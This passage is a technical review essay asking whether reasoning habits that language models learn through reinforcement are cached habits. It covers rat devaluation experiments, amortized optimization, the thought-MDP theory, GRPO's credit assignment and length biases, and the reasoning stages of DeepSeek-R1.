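# Reasoning strategies learned by reinforcement as cached habits

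## The claim and the concepts it needs

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length before they answer a question. Developers train them largely by rewarding correct final answers, and during that training the models settle into recognisable patterns, such as opening with stock phrases, going back over earlier steps, and dropping one approach to try another. On one view, an agent that reasons at length works out afresh how to achieve its goals, so it depends less on stored judgements of what is useful. On the other view, the model's way of reasoning is itself a stored judgement, learned from past reward, so a model that reasons at length has only exchanged one kind of stored judgement for another.

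The forum essay *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* gives the idea behind the first view. An agent wants most things as a means to something else, and working out the value of a means (its instrumental value) from the agent's ends and its picture of the world takes a lot of computation. So the agent calculates the value once and caches it, meaning that it stores the result for reuse. Cached values can come to conflict with one another or with the ends they were supposed to serve. The agent can detect a conflict by checking whether the value of each state equals the reward it brings plus the value of what follows (the Bellman equation), and fixing it may take a good deal of "thinking and reflection".

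*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) treats the behaviours reasoning models are known for, including backtracking, verification and planning, as a learned strategy for handling reasoning problems. The strategy works well across problems overall but often fails on individual ones, which makes it sound a little like a habit. Another forum post, *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, describes agency as a minor algorithm inside a network that comes to outperform the network's fixed rules of thumb in unfamiliar surroundings. But it also calls agency "little more than a menagerie of meta-heuristics", meaning rules of thumb one level up.

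### How reasoning models learn

A chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself before its final answer. Chains of thought are older than reasoning models. According to *Towards Understanding the Cognitive Habits of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Wei and colleagues got ordinary language models to produce them in 2022, and later researchers trained models on collections of good worked reasoning. These collections are expensive because experts have to produce them.

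Reasoning models learn mainly by reinforcement, in which the system tries something and a reward makes what it did more likely next time. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In the announcement, quoted in *o1 a technical primer*, OpenAI credited reinforcement learning with teaching the model "how to think productively", but it did not disclose the details of the method. The newsletter Interconnects argued that o1 used only one long chain of thought, without the separate search program that some observers supposed was running behind the answers. The primer likewise describes o1 as getting better at implicit search, with no explicit search algorithm.

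Outcome-rewarded training scores only the final answer, while the alternative, process reward, also scores partial solutions. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with a simple outcome reward that depended only on whether a mathematics answer was correct. Outcome reward tends to make the whole text that led to a correct answer more likely, including sentences that didn't help reach it. Training produces a policy, a learned rule that gives the probability of each next word based on the text so far.

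### Habit and planning in animals

The claim about language models uses the central idea of a test that psychologists use to distinguish habits from planned actions. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the test. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters give them pellets together with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them sick, and the rats come to reject the food. A control group receives the same pellets and injections on separate days, so it keeps its taste for the pellets. Finally, both groups return to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

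In the outcome-devaluation test, a rat that presses because it wants a pellet should press less than the controls. If it presses just as much, for a pellet it would refuse to eat, it is pressing out of habit. The lever must deliver no food in the last stage, so that the rat cannot learn from the result of pressing during the test. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) point out in *Hierarchical Action Control* that when pressing does deliver the devalued food, even extensively trained animals adjust quickly, since they can learn from getting it.

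Whether an action becomes a habit depends on training, but not on repetition alone. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Adams in which moderately trained rats stopped pressing after the food had lost its value, while extensively trained rats carried on. Rats that can press whenever they like may form a habit within about 360 rewarded presses. Yet when Bouton and his colleagues rewarded pressing only during a 30-second tone, the rats were still pressing for the sake of the food after about 1,054 rewarded presses. Rats did form a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet, but not when only half the tones did. Bouton suggests that an animal stops attending to what it is doing when the reward becomes predictable. He also found that habits weaken in a new setting, so they are not necessarily permanent.

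Gershman and colleagues connect all this with two kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free learning estimates the average reward that has followed each action, in effect caches these values in a look-up table, and favours the actions with high values. Model-based learning builds a model of where each action leads and what reward is available there, then plans by searching that model.

After devaluation, a model-free animal keeps pressing the lever because it updates the value of a press only when it presses and experiences the consequence, and the sickness happened elsewhere. A planner stops pressing because it can connect the press to the pellet and the pellet to the sickness. Planning takes more computation, and people whose working memory is busy with another task choose more like model-free learners.

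The test is less clean than it looks. A confused or forgetful planner also fails to respond when an outcome loses its value, as Balleine and Dezfouli observe, and they think the usual equation of habit with model-free control begs the question. (They also deny the name of habit to a learned tendency to select goals, which others have proposed.)

Studies of people show that the devaluation test can be badly misleading. Tricomi and colleagues had reported that people trained for three days, unlike those trained for one, kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. Three later studies failed to reproduce this effect of training, and two of them concluded that the task must create habits within a single day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tried a better form of devaluation, replacing the snack with money so that the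 devalued response led to a loss. Among 107 participants, the amount of training again made no difference, but most people adjusted their behaviour. Habit-like responding was more common where the devaluation had been less effective and where participants had misunderstood the instructions. Those people were probably still pursuing something they thought was worth having.

Hanna and Corrado (2025) note in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* that model-free learning resembles what psychologists call System 1, which is fast and effortless, while planning resembles System 2, which is slow and effortful. Reasoning language models don't fit this pairing. Their long deliberation looks like planning, but it comes from model-free training, the kind of learning that theorists hold responsible for a rat's habits. Hanna and Corrado analyse this deliberation as a series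 of thought actions, which are steps that change only the agent's internal state.

Training that stores values can still produce a network that plans, so the training method alone does not show that the planning is fake. Hanna and Corrado also cite work by Guez and colleagues, who trained game-playing networks by model-free learning alone, and a later study by Bush and colleagues, who examined such a network and found that it generated and evaluated sequences of future actions.

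### Direct and amortized optimization

Machine learning has a similar contrast that fits language models better because it doesn't depend on animal experiments. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, by Beren Millidge, distinguishes two ways of finding a good answer. Direct optimization searches for the best solution when a problem arises, as a chess program does when it explores the tree of possible moves before each turn. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from problems to solutions in advance and afterwards only applies it. The term comes from accounting, where a large cost is spread over many periods. Here, a large amount of computation is done once, during learning, and spread over every later use.

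Millidge takes his formulas from statistics, where the solution is a set of parameters θ that accounts for some data x. For direct optimization:

θ⋆ = argmin over θ of KL[ q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ) ]

Here p is the joint probability that a model of the world gives to data and parameters together, q is a candidate distribution, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the one lies from the other. In words: take this x, and search for the θ that brings the candidate as close as possible to what the model implies. For amortized optimization:

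φ⋆ = argmin over φ of E[ L(θ⋆, f(x; φ)) ]

Here the data set contains many problems x with their solutions θ⋆. The function f, typically a neural network with weights φ, predicts a solution for each problem, L measures the prediction's error, and E averages that error over the data set. Training adjusts the weights to make the average error as small as possible. (Millidge writes θ on the left of this second line too, though the search is over φ.) Solving a new problem then takes one evaluation of f and no search.

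The amortized method is faster because its search, in the second formula, is over before x arrives, while the search in the first formula begins only afterward. *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* (Amos, 2023) puts the speedup at many orders of magnitude when similar problems recur, because the learner exploits the structure they share. Relying on that structure is also a weakness, because when a problem lacks it, the learned function can only extrapolate from its training, whereas a direct optimizer with the right model can search again. Millidge uses chess to illustrate how much data the amortized method needs. A searching program needs the rules and a great deal of computing power, while an amortized player needs to see millions of games.

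Most capable systems mix direct and amortised optimisation. AlphaGo, the Go program, uses a learned function to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and then searches among them. A commentary on the post, *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, describes the two as ends of a spectrum, with people somewhere in the middle. In the comments on *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, the writer Gwern likewise describes a range from hardwired reflex to hours of explicit deliberation. He adds that "amortized" may be a better word than "cached", because a cache suggests things an agent knows, while training more often stores things it does. This point applies well to reasoning models. If anything is cached in their reasoning, it is a way of proceeding, and not necessarily the answers.

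Reasoning models may combine amortized and direct optimization. Millidge counts model-free reinforcement learning as amortized, but he also thinks that asking a language model to reason step by step draws out a very basic form of direct optimization. The model's weights hold a mapping fixed in training, but the text it produces word by word may still amount to a search through possibilities for the problem at hand.

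### Two versions of the claim

The claim that learned reasoning is a cached habit has a weak and a strong version, and it is easy to argue for the weak one and then assume the strong one without further argument.

On the weak version of the claim, ways of reasoning are learned responses to cues. A cue in the problem, or in the text the model has written so far, prompts it to open in a certain way, check a step, turn back or stop, because doing so was associated with reward in the past. On the strong version, it follows that recomputation (working out afresh which means serve which ends) only moves the cache. The agent now relies on a stored judgement that a certain way of looking for means is good, rather than a stored judgement that a certain means is good. More reasoning doesn't remove this reliance on stored judgements if every further layer is stored as well.

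The "therefore" needs an argument. Suppose a pupil has practised long division until the sight of a division problem triggers the procedure without thought. The weak version is true of this pupil. But the pupil has stored a procedure rather than answers, and can use it to divide numbers that nobody has divided before. The pupil does depend on a stored judgement that long division is the right method, which does harm only when that judgement is wrong, as when a problem merely looks like division and the pupil divides anyway. The strong version has force to the extent that reasoning models make this kind of mistake, continuing a stored procedure after the facts of the case have made it pointless and failing to detect that this has happened.

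### Four marks of a habit

Everything a trained network does is learned, and every word it writes depends on the words before it. If that were enough to make its reasoning habitual, the claim would be true of a model that reasoned flawlessly, and it would be trivial. The claim needs marks that a piece of reasoning could fail to show. Four will serve:

1. A cue sets it off.
2. It ignores whether it helps in the present case.
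3. It persists against instruction.
4. It varies little across problems.

Balleine and Dezfouli similarly describe animal habits as fast, fixed in form, bound into longer sequences of actions, and insensitive to consequences. Speed does little to help identify habits in written reasoning, since a model produces words at about the same rate in a pointless check as in a useful one.

The best recent evidence about cues comes from Wang and colleagues, who compare their results to Pavlov's conditioning of dogs. They worked with base models, which have been trained only to predict text. When they forced the responses of one such model, Olmo-3-7B, to begin with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. In their own training run, reinforcement learning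 raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. They then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a portion of the training text and trained the model again. Responses that began with "Chicken" now reached 37.2% accuracy, against 2.4% without the edit. The word contains no advice about mathematics, so its effect must come from the learned association. "Okay" also helped only in its usual place, the first or second paragraph of a response, and lowered accuracy from the third onwards.

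This result strongly supports the weak version, although past reward did not store the habit on its own. The association between "Okay" and careful reasoning came from text that the model had learned to predict, and reward then made the cue more frequent. The result gives the strong version little support, because a correct solution to the problem often followed the cue, which shows that a trigger can start flexible reasoning as well as rigid reasoning.

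The most important test is whether the model takes a step even when it is useless, which is the counterpart of the devaluation test. The experimenter finds a move the model usually makes, such as a second check of the arithmetic, and sets a problem in which that move cannot affect the answer. If the model makes it anyway, the check resembles the rat's pressing the lever for food it would refuse. Given the results of Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, the experimenter must also establish that the model could tell the move was useless. A check that looks wasteful to an experimenter who knows the answer may be sensible for a model that does not.

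If a model continues a behavior after being told to stop, that is evidence of a habit, but stopping is much weaker evidence against one. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues note that people can suppress even strongly ingrained habits, and that experimenters reveal habits by making participants respond quickly. A model that stops checking when a user asks it to may likewise be suppressing a habit. A model that continues may have misread the request, as some of the human participants misread their instructions.

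Using the same strategy across problems is the easiest sign of a cached habit to measure, but the weakest on its own, because good methods also recur. A pupil can reasonably do long division the same way throughout an exercise book. Repetition becomes evidence of a habit when the problems differ in a way that should change the model's method, but the method stays the same.

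## Theory of how outcome rewards train steps of thought

A written thought earns no reward itself and changes nothing outside the model, so it is not obvious why model-free reinforcement learning should produce long deliberation. Hanna and Corrado explain this by adding thoughts to the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Their results can be used to predict when an agent will learn to think and when it will stop. How a training algorithm divides credit for a correct answer among thousands of written words is a separate problem, and it matters at least as much to the claim that learned reasoning is a habit.

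### The thought MDP

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step an agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces later rewards, so a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full amount. The value v of a policy in a state is the expected total discounted reward from following the policy from that state.

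Hanna and Corrado's thought MDP extends a standard MDP with a set of thought states, a set of thought actions, and a rule for how each thought action changes the thought state. An agent in environment state s and thought state τ chooses either an ordinary action or a thought action. An ordinary action can change s and bring reward, but it doesn't affect τ. A thought action changes only τ and brings no reward. Since the policy depends on both s and τ, the agent may behave differently in the same environment state once its thought state has changed. Each thought state therefore picks out a sub-policy, a way of behaving that the agent's policy already contains.

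The proofs assume that a thought action taken in a given situation always leads to the same new thought state. They also assume that the agent can reach some positive reward from every state and that rewards are never negative, since an agent that expected a punishment could otherwise put it off by thinking forever. Hanna and Corrado discount rewards equally for a step of thought and a step of action, though they mention that a smaller discount for thought would suit an agent that thinks faster than it acts.

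Language models fit this scheme with some relabelling. The environment state is the question plus the text that counts as the answer, and the thought state is the rest of what the model has written. Each token (the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step) is a thought action if it is in the chain of thought and an ordinary action if it is in the answer. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 puts its chain of thought between special markers, and the program that checks the answer ignores everything between them.

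### When an agent learns to think

Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealised form of learning with two alternating steps. The learner first computes the value of its current policy in every state. Then, in each state, it switches to whichever action looks best, on the assumption that it will follow the old policy afterwards. An ordinary action a and a thought action c, which leads to thought state τ′, are worth:

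q(s, τ, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ v(s′, τ) ]

q(s, τ, c) = γ · v(s, τ′)

Here s′ is the next environment state, and E averages over the possible next states. The thought earns no reward and adds one step of discounting, so any value it has comes from what the agent will do from τ′.

Their Theorem 5 is that if an agent currently acts in (s, τ) and switches to the thought c when it improves its policy, then v(s, τ′) must be greater than v(s, τ). The thought had a higher value than every ordinary action, including the one the agent was taking, so v(s, τ) is less than γ · v(s, τ′), which cannot exceed v(s, τ′). An agent therefore learns to think only if the thought switches it to a better sub-policy that it already has. The converse doesn't hold, since the sub-policy has to be better by enough to make up for the delay.

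Corollary 8 extends this to a sequence of thoughts. If policy improvement selects a thought in τ that leads to τ′, and another in τ′ that leads to τ″, then v(s, τ″) > v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ), so each thought leads to a better way of acting than the last. Hanna and Corrado therefore compare thinking to planning at the moment of decision, which also improves the agent's choice just in its current state, but the thoughts in their model don't involve looking ahead.

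This matters for both versions of the claim about habits. A thought helps by bringing up a competence that training has already stored. That resembles caching, but the competence may be as general as the pupil's long division. Under the theorem, the decision to think is also learned in advance. Between policy updates, the agent takes its stored thought in a given state whether or not it is still worthwhile.

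More surprisingly, an optimal policy never thinks (Proposition 4). Suppose an optimal policy took k thoughts in some state and then acted. Its value there would be γ^k times the value of acting from the final thought state. The agent could do better by storing that final behaviour under its original thought state and acting at once, so the policy wasn't optimal. In this model, thinking is useful only while the agent's direct responses are still poor, because a perfect agent already has the right action cached for every situation.

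In their example, ten environment states lie in a row with the goal at the right-hand end, there are two thought states, and the discount factor is 0.9. The initial policy always walks away from the goal in the first thought state and towards it in the second. After one round of policy iteration, the agent has learned to switch to the second thought state and then walk to the goal. After four rounds, it walks straight to the goal from nearby states but still thinks first in distant ones. After ten rounds, it no longer thinks before walking to the goal from any state.

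Policy iteration in this form computes every value exactly, whereas in real training the agent has to find success by trial and error. Hanna and Corrado also have a result for this case. Let p₀ be a lower bound on the chance of reaching the goal from the first thought state, p₁ the same for the second, and p_c a lower bound on the chance that the untrained agent takes the thought that leads from the first to the second. If p_c · p₁ is greater than p₀, being able to think lowers an upper bound on how hard the problem is to learn. For example, the condition holds if p₀ = 0.01, p₁ = 0.5 and p_c = 0.1, because the product is 0.05. An agent that almost never takes the thought by chance doesn't get this benefit, however good the thought would be.

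The result of reinforcement therefore depends on what the policy contains before training begins. To test whether language models start in a suitable state, Hanna and Corrado asked eleven of them to add five four-digit numbers. One version of the prompt included only the addition problem. The other also included the correct partial sums, so 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850 was followed by two intermediate lines and then 20018 + 6850. Every model was more accurate with the partial sums. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 5.06% to 96.10%, while Tulu-2-7b rose only from 0.3% to 28.5%.

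These gains are less impressive because Hanna and Corrado wrote the partial sums themselves, which left the models only one addition to do. The test does show that a good thought state greatly helps a model that has had no reinforcement on the task, but not that the models would reach that state on their own. Hanna and Corrado did not go on to train them.

They did train an agent in a much simpler world, a five-by-five grid. The agent could move or output the letters A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. It first learned to imitate a player that announced A and went to the lower right corner, or announced B and went to the upper left, switching between these goals at random. Reinforcement then rewarded it for a new task, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. Agents without the earlier training learned nothing. An agent with that training but without the letters learned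 slowly, apparently because two or three downward moves in a row could also trigger the routine of walking to the lower right. The agent with both the training and the letters learned much faster than the rest.

That agent spent about 30% of its steps on letters at first and about 15% at the end, which matches two letters in a 14-step episode. By then it output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second. Training removed the surplus thoughts but kept the two that worked as cues, so it did not reach the thoughtless optimum of Proposition 4. The letters work as cues in the same way as the word "Okay" in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

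### Discounting and the pressure to stop

In this theory, the agent stops thinking when another thought would improve its action too little to offset the discount. Suppose γ = 0.9, acting now is worth 0.30, and acting after one thought is worth 0.80. The thought is then worth 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the agent thinks. If further training improves its immediate response until acting now is worth 0.75, the thought is still worth 0.72, so the agent acts immediately, even though it would act slightly better if it thought first. At this discount, the agent thinks only if a thought would raise the value of acting by more than a ninth.

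Without a discount (γ = 1), the thought is worth its full 0.80 and still beats the immediate response's 0.75, which is sensible if only accuracy matters. But once the immediate response also improves to 0.80, the two options tie, and the agent has no reason under this objective to drop the thought. Proposition 4 fails for the same reason, because with γ = 1 the factor γ^k is also 1 and skipping k useless thoughts gains nothing. This last step is an inference from Hanna and Corrado's equations, as they do not treat the undiscounted case.

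The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that developers of language models commonly set the discount factor to 1, because every answer has a finite length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same practice. Developers who keep their training methods secret may do something else. A discount factor of 0.9 would not work for language models, because each token is a step. At the first token of a chain of thought only 200 tokens long, the reward for a correct answer would be discounted to less than a billionth of its full value.

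A discount very close to 1 is workable, and Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what it does. If a correct final answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the discounted value of a policy π is approximately:

J(π) ≈ p(π) · [ 1 − (1 − γ) · (L(π) − 1) ]

Here p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the successful attempts. When γ is close enough to 1, differences in p dominate, and L decides only between policies that are equally accurate. When γ is exactly 1, the length term vanishes. With γ = 0.9999, two policies that are both right 80% of the time, in 200 and 300 tokens, score about 0.784 and 0.776, a slight preference for the shorter one.

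Ayoub and colleagues then trained models with and without the discount, applying it only to the tokens of the chain of thought. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.06% without the discount and 91.07% with it, while its average response shrank from 218 tokens to 170. On the harder MATH set, the same model's average response shrank from 491 tokens to 385, and its accuracy went from 64.80% to 64.55%. The undiscounted models were evidently writing a fair amount of unneeded text, as the inference from the thought MDP predicts. These results call for some caution because the researchers tried several discounts and reported the one that gave the shortest responses among those that preserved accuracy in training. They also limited responses to 4,096 tokens or fewer in the main experiments, which kept these chains of thought short by the standards of reasoning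 models.

Pressure to be brief can also make a model reason worse. Ayoub and colleagues found that a model can learn to stop early and forget how to reason if its policy changes too fast, so they added a penalty to slow the change. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that with a lower discount factor on the correctness reward, the model learned to abandon any approach that did not quickly produce an answer, and performance fell when the factor was too low.

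Models trained without a discount still face some pressure to stop. Training imposes a maximum length, and an answer that exceeds it may receive no reward. Developers who want shorter reasoning often add an explicit penalty, making the reward correctness plus a length term, as *DLER* (2025) describes. Many training methods also penalize the model for departing from a reference version of itself. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) notes that this penalty accumulates token by token and so lowers the reward of long responses, and its experiments used an extra reward for length to compensate. Fatemi and colleagues point out that long reasoning can also go astray, falling into endless repetition or a detour from which the model never returns. All these pressures act on length as a whole, without distinguishing useless checks from useful ones.

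### How GRPO shares out credit

Thought MDPs assign a value to each thought separately. The algorithms that train reasoning models are much cruder. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from DeepSeek's work on mathematical models and which DeepSeek later used on a larger scale for R1, has the model answer the same question several times. An automatic checker gives each answer a reward R, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer i:

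A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training therefore makes every token more likely if the answer was better than average, and less likely if it was worse.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right six times. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.577, and each wrong one −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.732. Adding up the advantages of the answers that contain some phrase, such as "let me double-check", gives the net push on that phrase:

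| Right answers with the phrase (of 6) | Wrong answers with the phrase (of 2) | Net push |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | +1.155 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1.155 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |

The phrase in the first row gets a push of +1.155 even if it changed nothing in any of the answers. Only its company counts. If a of the k right answers contain the phrase, and b of the G − k wrong ones, the net push can also be written as:

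G · σ · [ a/k − b/(G − k) ]

G is the number of answers and σ is the standard deviation. The bracket compares how common the phrase is among right answers with how common it is among wrong ones. In the second row, the phrase occurs in half of each, so the push is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the general form of this for the whole update, whose direction is the contrast between right and wrong answers and whose strength is σ.

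If a phrase unrelated to correctness appears in six of the eight answers by chance, it can be distributed over them in 28 ways. Twelve of these give a total of +1.155, fifteen give −1.155, and one (all six right answers and neither wrong one) gives +3.464. The average is exactly zero, so luck can make such a phrase more or less likely, but repeated training doesn't push it steadily either way.

However, training can reinforce a phrase that accompanies success without causing it. Suppose a model writes "let me double-check" only after reaching a result, and its wrong attempts often fail to reach one. The phrase will be more common in right attempts than in wrong ones across many questions, so training will keep making it more likely, even if the check never catches an error. Outcome reward could therefore produce a habitual check, one that the model makes whether or not it can affect the answer.

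Once a phrase appears in all eight answers, the net push on it is zero again, as in the last row of the table, because the algorithm learns from differences between answers in the group. Training therefore doesn't discourage the phrase, even if it is useless or mildly harmful. It can do so only if the model happens to leave the phrase out of some answers and those answers do better.

A whole group can also provide no learning signal. When all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight provide no signal. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. So as a model masters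 a kind of question, GRPO provides less signal about how to reason through it, and the reasoning the model uses by then tends to stay.

These calculations simplify a good deal:

- Real updates change the network's weights, which all phrases share, so a push on one phrase also affects others.
- A phrase comes after different text in each answer, and the pushes cancel exactly only if the network treats those contexts alike.
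- The full algorithm limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and it may add the charge for departing from a reference model.
- The figures use the standard deviation of the eight answers themselves. The variant that statisticians use for samples, which divides by seven in place of eight, would give +0.540 and −1.620. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.
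- The table counts each answer's tokens at full weight, whereas GRPO divides by the answer's length.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) presents a method that assigns credit to separate segments of a chain of thought and looks for places where the model drifts from its answer, because a penalty on token count discourages necessary and unnecessary reasoning alike. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that models rewarded for individual steps may learn to use the transition words and logical markers of careful reasoning without the substance. That would strengthen reasoning templates, the moves and phrases that recur across different problems.

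### The length bias

GRPO divides by answer length, so each token in an answer i of |o_i| tokens has the weight A_i / |o_i| in the update. In the example above, a wrong answer of 500 tokens carries a penalty of 0.0035 per token, and one of 2,000 tokens carries 0.0009. Liu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones, which they call a response-level length bias. They argue that this bias accounts for part of the growth in answer length in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement directly from a base model. Observers had taken that growth as a sign of developing skill.

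The bias can also turn a neutral phrase into a favoured one. The phrase that appears in three right answers and one wrong answer gets a net push of zero when all four are the same length. If the right answers are 500 tokens long and the wrong one 2,000, the net push becomes 3 × 0.577 / 500 − 1.732 / 2000, or about +0.0026, because the wrong answer now has too little weight to cancel the right ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer in Qwen3-1.7B-Base under GRPO, so phrases typical of long, failing attempts may well avoid much of the penalty.

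Liu and colleagues identify a second bias. Dividing by the standard deviation (σ) gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. This is compatible with Bay and Yearick's finding that the model learns most from an evenly split group, because the even split still gets the strongest update. The strength of the update is σ with the division and σ² without it. A group with seven right answers out of eight has a σ of 0.33, against 0.50 for an even split, so the division raises its relative weight from 44% to 66% of the even split's.

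The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions and uses a constant in place of the answer's length. Liu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on Qwen2.5-1.5B with questions from MATH. Under both, responses grew longer as reward rose. When the gains in reward slowed, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. Wrong answers on the test sets were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and the model reasoned about as well. This is good evidence that GRPO's formula contributed to the extra length. Not all the growth was an artefact of the formula, since some remained after the correction.

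Other researchers dispute how much the division matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance within a single step, and larger in a related algorithm, GSPO. Fatemi and colleagues think that Liu and colleagues misread the formula, because the sum over tokens grows along with the length that divides it. They reach a similar conclusion by considering the "stop" token that ends every answer. When an answer is wrong, training makes all its tokens less likely, including that one, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. If this argument is right, changing the divisor would not remove this part of the effect.

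Fatemi and colleagues also ran an experiment with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate values. They trained a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that they chose because the model never solved them. Every attempt earned the same reward of −0.5, so no way of reasoning ever did better than another. The responses still grew longer as training lowered the loss, the quantity the algorithm is designed to minimise. At least some long deliberation can therefore grow without ever having helped. Their analysis attributes the growth to PPO averaging the reward over the tokens in a response, which makes a negative reward weigh less when there are more tokens. Liu and colleagues found this division by length in all five of the open-source PPO programs they examined.

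GRPO doesn't always lengthen reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO to answer questions about sound shortened its responses almost to nothing, because it could earn the reward with a terse answer and no visible reasoning. This fits the thought MDP, where an agent learns to think only if thinking leads to better actions than acting directly. It also limits how much we can attribute to the length bias, since the same algorithm can remove reasoning when the model has little use for it. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) suggests that the difficulty of the training questions is the deciding factor. Hard questions produce many wrong answers, which push length up until the model can solve most of the questions.

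### What the theory leaves out

Hanna and Corrado's proofs treat each combination of environment state and thought state as a separate entry, so learning to think in one state has no effect on any other. A language model uses the same weights for all problems, so a check reinforced on hard algebra may also become more likely on simple addition. The claim about habits depends on this kind of spread, but the theory neither predicts it nor rules it out. A model might learn which problems call for the check, or learn to check everything.

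The thought MDP also takes the agent's initial sub-policies as given, and Hanna and Corrado leave open where these come from outside language. It does not describe what happens inside the network during writing, where a model might plan without putting the plan into words. The arithmetic of GRPO shows whether training pushes a phrase's probability up or down, given counts of the right and wrong answers that contain it, but those counts have to come from real models. Observation and experiment are needed to find out whether trained models overthink, which patterns of reasoning reward selects, and whether training can end in template collapse, where the reasoning no longer depends on the problem.

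## What the reasoning text of trained models shows

OpenAI kept o1's chains of thought private, so outsiders had little to study until DeepSeek released R1, whose reasoning anyone can read. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) read chains of thought from R1 by hand to find the recurring parts. They then had GPT-4o, another language model, label those parts in 400 chains, and checked its labels. The chains came from mathematics problems, grammatically confusing sentences, requests for harmful information, and questions paired with true, false or irrelevant passages.

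### The stages of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

R1's reasoning has the same four stages in all these tasks:

1. Problem definition: the model restates the problem and what it has to find.
2. Bloom: it breaks the problem into parts and reaches a first answer. This is usually the longest cycle.
3. Reconstruction: it goes back over the first attempt, often starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively". This stage can repeat many times.
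4. Final decision: it declares itself confident and gives the answer.

In one example, the question is how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 quickly gets 3. It then repeats the sum, checks whether "half that much" could mean half of something else, rereads the question, tries "half of the total", rejects that reading, and answers 3. Marjanović and colleagues call this repeated checking rumination.

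The length of the problem definition hardly varied between tasks, and most of the variation in length came from reconstruction. Later cycles tended to be short, with the model either repeating an earlier check or dropping a new idea halfway. Occasionally, in a longer cycle, the model tried a new approach and followed it through to an answer.

Some of this repetition is reasonable. Another problem is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them, including Pierre, want to sit together. R1 found the right answer, 720, in its first cycle. A second method gave 240, because it counted only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the trio. R1 was still comparing the two results in its thirteenth cycle, and by the twentieth it had a third answer, 480. The conflicting results were a good reason to keep working, but R1 kept repeating the faulty count without finding the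 error in it.

The researchers measured rumination by how many of a chain's five-word sequences were repeats and how varied its vocabulary was. Harder mathematics problems produced more repetition and less variety. Some of the added repetition may come from length alone, since a longer text has more earlier phrases to repeat.

R1's remarks about its own confidence look more like stock phrases. Marjanović and colleagues read a fairly small number of reasoning chains and found that the model often re-examined a claim it had just called certain, so these remarks poorly predicted whether it would stop reasoning. They also found that R1 wrote longer chains for sentences that people find hard to process, but repeated itself over the simple sentences included for comparison.

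Reward alone may not have produced these stages. Before a final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 600,000 extensively filtered reasoning examples from an earlier version of the model. Marjanović and colleagues therefore warn that the selection of training text may have shaped the patterns.

### Length and accuracy

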